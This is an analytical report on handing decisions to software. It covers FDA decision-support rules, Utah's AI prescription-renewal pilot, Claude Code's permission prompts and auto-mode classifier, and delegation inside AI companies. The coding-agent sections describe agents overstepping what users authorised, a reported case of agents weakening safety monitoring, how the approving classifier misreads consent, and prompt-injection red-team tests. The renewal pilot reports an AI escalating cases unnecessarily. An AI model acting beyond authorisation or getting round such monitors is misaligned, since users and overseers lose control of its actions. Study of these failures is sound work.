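Some decision support software needs no FDA clearance because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Under another condition, described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software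 must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the overall framework as intact but with room for new kinds of output.

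This change is modest on paper, and it can make software more useful, because a list padded with bad options doesn't help a doctor. But a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking. The legal test is whether a doctor can review the reasons, not whether doctors do, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they always will. A tool could therefore determine most decisions in practice while still legally counting as one that only informs a professional.

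Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. They quote its commissioner, Marty Makary, who said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026).

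The FDA has also encouraged software that remains under its review. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but doesn't permit sales. A radiologist would still have to approve each draft, much as the doctors in the warfarin example had to sign each order after the tool began filling it in.

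### Drift with and without evidence

What separates evidence-based adoption from the failure in the warfarin example is whether somebody tested the whole transfer.

| Case | Authority the software gained | Test of the whole transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts | Almost none | None needed |
| Diabetic eye screening | The screening result, in one step | A trial of the same task |
| MASAI | The choice of who gets a second reader | A randomised comparison with two radiologists |
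| ChestLink | Final reports on some normal X-rays | Supervised pilots, then a test on existing X-rays |
| Vara's certified software | Final reports on clearly normal mammograms | The main study kept radiologists reading |

Diabetic eye screening and MASAI are examples of evidence-based adoption. ChestLink is a mixed case because its makers introduced it cautiously, but its pilots were run with supervision that hospitals may remove under its certificate. The hip implant shows how a moving baseline can undermine safety, though an implant cannot gain decision-making authority.

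Breast screening as a whole comes closest to the process in the warfarin example. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* lists three ways to use Vara's software: decision support, independent second reading and autonomous triage. A screening programme could adopt them in that order and go from two radiologists per mammogram to none for many women. Vara says that any rollout will follow national guidelines, so a health authority could still require a trial of autonomous triage before allowing it.

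The choice of comparison in that trial would matter a great deal. MASAI and the Spanish study both used ordinary double reading, a fixed baseline. Suppose later trials instead compare each new arrangement with the latest one, and each accepts up to 20% more interval cancers, as MASAI did. Starting from MASAI's 1.76 per 1,000 women, two successful trials could allow the rate to reach 2.53, a 44% increase. Researchers can avoid this by continuing to compare with double reading, but that becomes harder once screening programmes stop using it.

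## Utah's prescription renewals: withdrawing physician review in stages

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the US that lets an AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Under the plan, doctors first check every renewal before it goes out, then every renewal afterwards, and finally only a sample. The warfarin committee followed a similar path, but Utah wrote all the stages into one document before the first patient used the system.

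### What the agreement allows

That document is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin.

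Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent health changes. It then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

To make this legal, Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, or some of its telehealth rules, against renewals made under the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. Patients can still sue. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol physicians set for the AI. Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, the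 AI will decide most of them, and the named physician will keep formal authority over prescriptions they may never see.

### The stages, and where the pilot stands

Press reports disagree about the stages. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases. The signed agreement matches neither report:

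| Stage | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Two | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The text signed in October 2025 set a single total of 250 patients for the whole drug list. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions in that group. The state's list of changes covers how the pilot enters stage two but includes no change to what doctors review during that stage, so the 10% figure probably belongs to stage three.

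The pilot was still in stage one about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state's FAQ, which is recent enough to cover pilots announced in October, says that Doctronic still needs approval to enter stage two. So far, then, a doctor has apparently approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The pilot's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

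### The first five months

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug, so the pilot's own data matter more.

The state published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of all cases to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

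The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If there were 250 cases, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor endorsed. The true share of such renewals could then plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

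The 97% also depends on how the reviewers' answers are combined. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each independently question 9% of renewals, 99% of renewals will be approved by at least one doctor, but only 83% by both. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is reassuring if doctors' disagreements are mostly a matter of taste, but less so if one doctor noticed something that the other missed.

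Both doctors also worked from information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way of knowing.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals because many of its escalations were overly cautious. If the system approved all of those cases, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%, and about one in nine approvals would be the kind of case it used to send to a doctor. His co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add more drugs to the list, possibly including injectable ones for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state however calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says that the office isn't rushing to reduce it.

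### What a clean review period proves

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is

(1 − e)^250.

If 1% of its renewals are bad, the system has about an 8% chance of getting through stage one with a perfect record. That chance falls to 5% at an error rate of about 1.2%, so a perfect record shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

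Even that assumes doctors recognise every error. If they catch only half, the true error rate could be about 2.4% despite a perfect record. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view may well miss some errors, as the experiments on automation bias showed.

The original count of 250 patients was a particularly weak test for the riskier drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If patients had requested all the drugs equally often, about seven of the 250 would have needed one of those five, and seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group lowers that figure to 1.2%. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave stage one. However, the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, so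 someone who renews every 30 days may be counted several times, and those renewals are not independent tests.

Stage two is a larger test. If doctors review one decision for each of 1,000 patients and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. But by the time a doctor finds a mistake, the patient may already have taken the wrong drug.

In stage three, doctors would review between 50 and 100 renewals in a month with 1,000. If 1.5% of renewals were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 22% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 47% of the time. Even with the larger sample, doctors would see only one or two of the month's 15 bad renewals on average. Pooling several months of reviews would soon reveal a steady error rate of 1.5%, but a slow rise would be harder to detect.

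These calculations apply only to the version of the system that the doctors reviewed. The agreement doesn't restart the count if Doctronic tunes its software, and it lists as a safety measure using clinical outcomes to retrain the AI. Retraining may well improve the system, but the new version could enter stage two based on reviews of the old one.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that members were essentially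 told "you don't have a say in it". The newspaper also reported that the programme's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every refill in stage one. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They described the board's role as advisory and invited it to examine the data.

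That is a good answer about stage one, but the board was objecting to renewals without a doctor's assessment. The programme is designed to remove the safeguard the state cited in its defence, and in stage three at least nine in ten renewals would be issued without that assessment.

The same problem affects the state's decision about medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full record, which might reveal failing kidneys or a new diagnosis that the patient didn't mention. It concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it recommends only encouraging patients to share their records or book a free video visit, because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate are 22% of Utah's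 adults.

The memo's best argument is that ordinary refills are often a poor standard of care. Clinicians approve requests from a queue after little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. An AI that asks every patient about side effects might do better. Making renewals easier could also prevent harm. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed.

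The memo's other arguments are weaker. One is again that a doctor reviews every renewal in stage one, but the memo doesn't call for revisiting the decision about records when that stage ends. Another is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, yet the memo requires current lab results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and two other drugs on the list.

The criticism led to changes. The memo called for regular doctor's visits for patients on some of the riskier drugs and directed Doctronic to delete a clause denying liability for malpractice. The state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. It also formed a working group with the board. According to the board's June minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026), one member complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this".

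### Limits on drift and gaps in the evidence

The design's greatest strength is that it sets out the whole sequence in advance. Critics could object to stage three while the pilot was still in stage one, as Public Citizen (2026) did when it warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The warfarin committee's critics had no such plan. The state must also approve the move to stage two and can end the agreement at any time, and the old rules apply again unless it decides to continue the pilot. This expiry date is a strong limit on drift, although the state can postpone it. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ now mentions up to two.

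The main weakness is that the agreement names benchmarks for each stage without giving them numbers. For instance, it requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI but doesn't say how often they must agree. Utah's newer pilots for starting treatment are stricter. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and the company can't apply to advance until agreement reaches 95%. Only one of Doctronic's two figures, 91% and 97%, would meet that threshold, so the state would have to choose which one counts. If it chooses after seeing the results, it can't easily show that it hasn't lowered its standard.

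Some mistakes may never enter the data. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a patient's usual doctor gets no alert about a renewal, although it appears in the Surescripts records. That doctor is often best placed to notice a problem. Doctronic must report harm to patients, but only harm it becomes aware of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents, as one would expect while doctors check every renewal. It also said most measures of benefit would come in later stages, so the state may have to decide whether to end advance review before it knows how much patients gain from the system.

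The independent review could fill some of these gaps, especially if the reviewing doctors judge cases without seeing the AI's answer. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an analysis in JAMA Health Forum found meaningful guardrails in the Doctronic pilot but called for independent evaluation and public reporting of its performance.

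None of these limits applies to the programme as a whole. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warned that after a first "yes" to AI in healthcare, its presence can quickly grow much larger than anyone envisioned. Utah soon let a second company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric drugs, with its own first stage of 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In April, officials had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's AI was strictly prohibited from starting new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that by October the state had approved three more pilots, including one in which another company's AI issues first prescriptions for acne.

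The acne pilot covers only low-risk creams and similar treatments, under tighter rules than Doctronic's, so the state had learned something from the first pilot. But Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Each agreement has its own scope and expiry date, but none limits the total number of decisions Utah hands to AI.

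## Permission prompts in coding agents: from asking every time to automatic approval

Utah set out in advance when doctors would stop checking the AI's renewals. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Programmers who use them usually decide for themselves when to stop checking, often with one click in the middle of another task. During 2026, Anthropic went further by having a second AI model, instead of the user, routinely approve Claude Code's commands.

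An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which developers call the harness. The model only produces text, so to delete a file it writes a request to run a delete command. The harness checks the request against its rules, then runs the command, refuses it or shows the user a permission prompt. It returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that one session may repeat this loop hundreds of times, and that the agent has all of its user's rights over the computer.

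### What each kind of approval permits

| Arrangement | When a person decides | What then runs without another question |
|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | Before each action | Only that action |
| Session approval | Once per session | Similar actions until the session ends |
| Permission rule | When saving the rule | Every matching action, in later sessions too |
| Isolated environment | When setting the boundary | Often anything that stays inside the boundary |
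| Automatic review | When choosing the mode, or never if it is the default | Whatever a second model allows |
| Bypass mode | When choosing the mode | Almost everything |

Session approvals and permission rules are the usual remedy for too many prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 agents in commercial use and found that these approvals keep widening what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found no way within the app of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a session's access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. The session still had that access when the user returned to it later.

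An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage an agent can do without requiring a review of each action. But the agent can still delete project files inside the sandbox, and the sandbox can block legitimate work such as running tests. According to Zhong and colleagues, when this happens, harnesses offer to run the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push some users to turn the sandbox off.

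### Why permission to run Python permits almost anything

Suppose an agent asks to run "python test_prices.py", a program that checks a shop's price calculations. The user has approved the same command nine times that morning, so she adds a rule allowing any command that begins with "python". She only meant to allow the price tests, but a Python program can delete a folder, upload a customer list or start any other program on the computer, so the agent can now do these things without asking her.

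Adding a second rule against the delete command wouldn't solve this. Python has its own function for deleting files, and Zhong and colleagues explain that a filter can't determine what a command will do from its text alone. The same is true of a person reading a prompt. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that file contains. In another of their examples, Codex asked to replace one word in one file and offered to stop asking about the editing command, which can change any file the user can change.

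Permissions that each look modest can also combine into a broad, risky one, as in the earlier example of 20 classes of decision. Suppose the user lets the agent edit files in the project folder and, a week later, lets it run the project's tests without asking. The agent can now run any code by writing it into a test file.

Many Claude Code users have written broad rules that let the agent run commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits nearly anything. The share of users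 with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

### Claude Code's changes in 2026

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command unless the user had chosen otherwise. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automatic review as a preview for customers on its Team plan. An administrator had to approve the feature before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic still recommended using it only in isolated environments.

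Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the review works. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no approval. A second model, the *classifier*, checks most other actions. It first makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it would have blocked. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

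On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it began doing the same in most of its other Claude apps. Those apps already had some automatic approval. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June, it created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval".

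Enterprise customers at first had to opt in to auto mode, but it is now their default too. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode on three plans on 26 August and on every plan by 12 November. Anthropic's official documentation, *permission modes*, confirms this for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283. Administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off. Manual approval is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for runs that a program starts without a person present.

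Within a few months, a programmer who never touched the settings therefore went from approving every command to approving hardly any. Anthropic also changed its advice. In March it recommended isolated environments, but in August it recommended personal review only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers use.

The classifier's rules have also changed. At launch, they blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, which normally holds the official version. According to the current documentation, they now allow this by default if the code breaks no other rule. Anthropic has also added blocks, for instance on requesting certain cloud credentials, so the classifier isn't necessarily more lenient overall. But the change to the main-branch rule gave the agent a new power over shared code without any user's approval, so it would not appear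 in a list of a company's own approvals.

### How often people say no

Anthropic justified the new default mainly by arguing that the old check had stopped working. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company had reported at launch. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

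Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, so the 97%, like the rare vetoes in the warfarin example, doesn't by itself show that people were careless. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, since a user may just want a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage when they get one question about the whole task instead of dozens about its parts.

The bypass figure is stronger evidence for Anthropic's case. In a quarter of sessions, users were already letting nearly all actions run without individual approval, so a classifier would replace little human review.

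### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew they were in a coding study and worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode.

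The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Keeping these inattentive testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Many of the same commands were apparently hard for both people and the classifier to catch.

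The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as similar requests pile up, would produce this pattern. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the planted command, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some way, such as working faster.

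The study has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published it while announcing the product change it supports. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than programmers with something to lose. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study couldn't test whether people become more alert after a near miss. Automation-bias research suggests that noticing a failure restores some attention. These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how careful programmers are at work, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that some of it would probably remain in a more realistic test.

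### Dangerous commands and unauthorised ones

The 89% applies to commands that look dangerous to anyone who reads them. The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 cases Anthropic collected from real work, in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. At launch it missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people had already caught them.

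In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Agents can make the same mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

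In an independent test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far more misses of this kind. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove stale experiment files without saying whose. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved.

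Across these tasks, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked legitimate work. Claude Code's blocked 37% of authorised actions, compared with 46% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of this failure came from missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Stronger models didn't reliably help. With the rules stated from the start, the three agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs.

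A classifier that reads every command still has to guess at limits the user forgot to write down, such as wanting only their own files deleted. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't drop out of these decisions entirely, because no model can recover an intention that the user never expressed. Users know what they intended, but a tired user may not read the command. Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on the same actions as the checkers, so nobody knows whether programmers would have caught more. Their results for Claude Code also rest on only 24 unauthorised actions, of which its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 on three occasions.

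### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in actual use. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only those from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

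This evidence is closer to real work than the experiment, but it is harder to interpret. Auto mode was still optional then, so the people who chose it may have been more skilled or kept it away from risky systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six serious incidents. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions the systems flagged.

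Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in outside content, and none of its 720 attempts on the Claude models succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks and the test shows little about the classifier.

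In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack that uses a project's instructions to get the agent to run a harmless-looking package that steals data.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

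Before auto mode existed, users were already letting Claude Code act without their approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic analysis of Claude Code use. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between user messages), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If so, people gave up less oversight than the rise in automatic approval suggests.

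A user who interrupts an agent that is rewriting the wrong module may lose only a few minutes, but an agent may delete a database before anyone can react. Many interruptions had nothing to do with safety. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, so it may partly reflect who keeps using the tool for 750 sessions.

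### Whether better questions would help

Programmers' accounts support both explanations of the high approval rate, inattention and reasonable trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% matched their attention to the risk, checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests.

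People tend to overestimate how careful they are, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey. Salerno and colleagues nevertheless conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a settled preference. This is useful to anyone designing permission rules, because a harness that turns ten quick clicks into a standing rule could make a tired user's habit permanent.

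Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated assistant to supervise for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

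| How participants controlled the assistant | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% |
| Decided only the actions that a model referred to them | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules first | 39.6% |

Participants who wrote rules set 81% of them to "ask me", which put off the decision until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Writing rules may have made them feel protected. But Yan didn't assign all participants to the three groups at random, and some may have approved a lounge pass because they wanted one.

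In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people approved nearly half of them, so the human decision was weaker than the automatic check. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem because it normally blocks an action and leaves the agent to find another way.

In Yan's study, participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They answered only 18 questions, each in plain language that named the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so people had good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones. The studies covered very different actions and can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that prompt design caused part of the failure Anthropic measured.

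Zhong and colleagues propose asking people to approve results instead of commands. They examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work freely but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before while asking the user fewer questions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to decide on. A password leak can't be undone, so the system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. Users might skim the final list of changes too, but they would have one list to read instead of hundreds of prompts.

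### A stronger check or a new approver

The case for Anthropic's change is that it replaced a check that hardly worked. In Anthropic's experiment, users let through 86% of dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 11%. Even if agents ran twice as many commands because nobody interrupted them, far fewer dangerous ones would get through. Auto mode also takes authority away from some agents. It sets aside a user's broad rules, such as the one for Python, so the classifier checks commands that previously ran unchecked. For the quarter of sessions that used to start in bypass mode, switching to auto mode adds a reviewer.

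For users who read every prompt, the same change gives the agent more authority. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that for these users auto mode is "arguably a regression" and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Whether the new default counts as drift therefore depends on how each user handled prompts before, and an average over all users hides the difference between the two groups.

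Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That baseline moves, because the average user was clicking through partly as a result of earlier design decisions. Claude Code showed too many prompts, offered a button to stop them, and accepted rules that permitted nearly anything. By August the human check was so weak that replacing it was easy to justify. A comparison with a fixed baseline would measure auto mode against a programmer who gets a few clear questions and has time to answer them. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison, and auto mode might outperform that programmer too.

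The change also affected who sets the criteria for approval. When programmers approved commands, their employer could decide what they should look for. Now Anthropic writes the classifier's default criteria and can revise them in a software update, as it did for code sent to the main branch. Customers can add their own rules, but most of the criteria come from Anthropic, which also makes the agent. The classifier usually runs on a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that an attack that misleads one language model may also mislead another meant to check it, although hiding outside content from the classifier reduces that risk.

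Many of the affected organisations never chose the new default. A team on an affected plan got it unless its administrator or members had already chosen another. An organisation can still require a person to approve particular actions, but it has to specify this in the settings. According to the documentation, the classifier applies a limit that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but may lose it when the software shortens a long session's history. An "ask" rule for pushes still produces a prompt in auto mode. The organisation also has to keep such rules few enough that people still read the prompts.

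## AI companies: delegating research work, its review and the decisions

AI companies also use coding agents to build their own next models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide this delegation into three transfers:

| Transfer | What agents take over | How far it has gone |
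|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing code, preparing training data, running experiments | Agents write over 90% of the code that Anthropic merges |
| Review | Checking other agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour | People at Anthropic read about 50 agent transcripts a week |
| Decisions | Choosing research questions, approving training runs and releases | People still set the main directions and approve releases |

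Pistillo and most of his colleagues work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building a tool to monitor AI agents and has announced a pilot that places six of its staff inside OpenAI. But most of the report's figures come from the AI companies' own documents.

### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic gave the figure of over 90% in November, when it announced its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models. The figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build, and it counts an agent's code the same whether an engineer read every line or accepted it unread.

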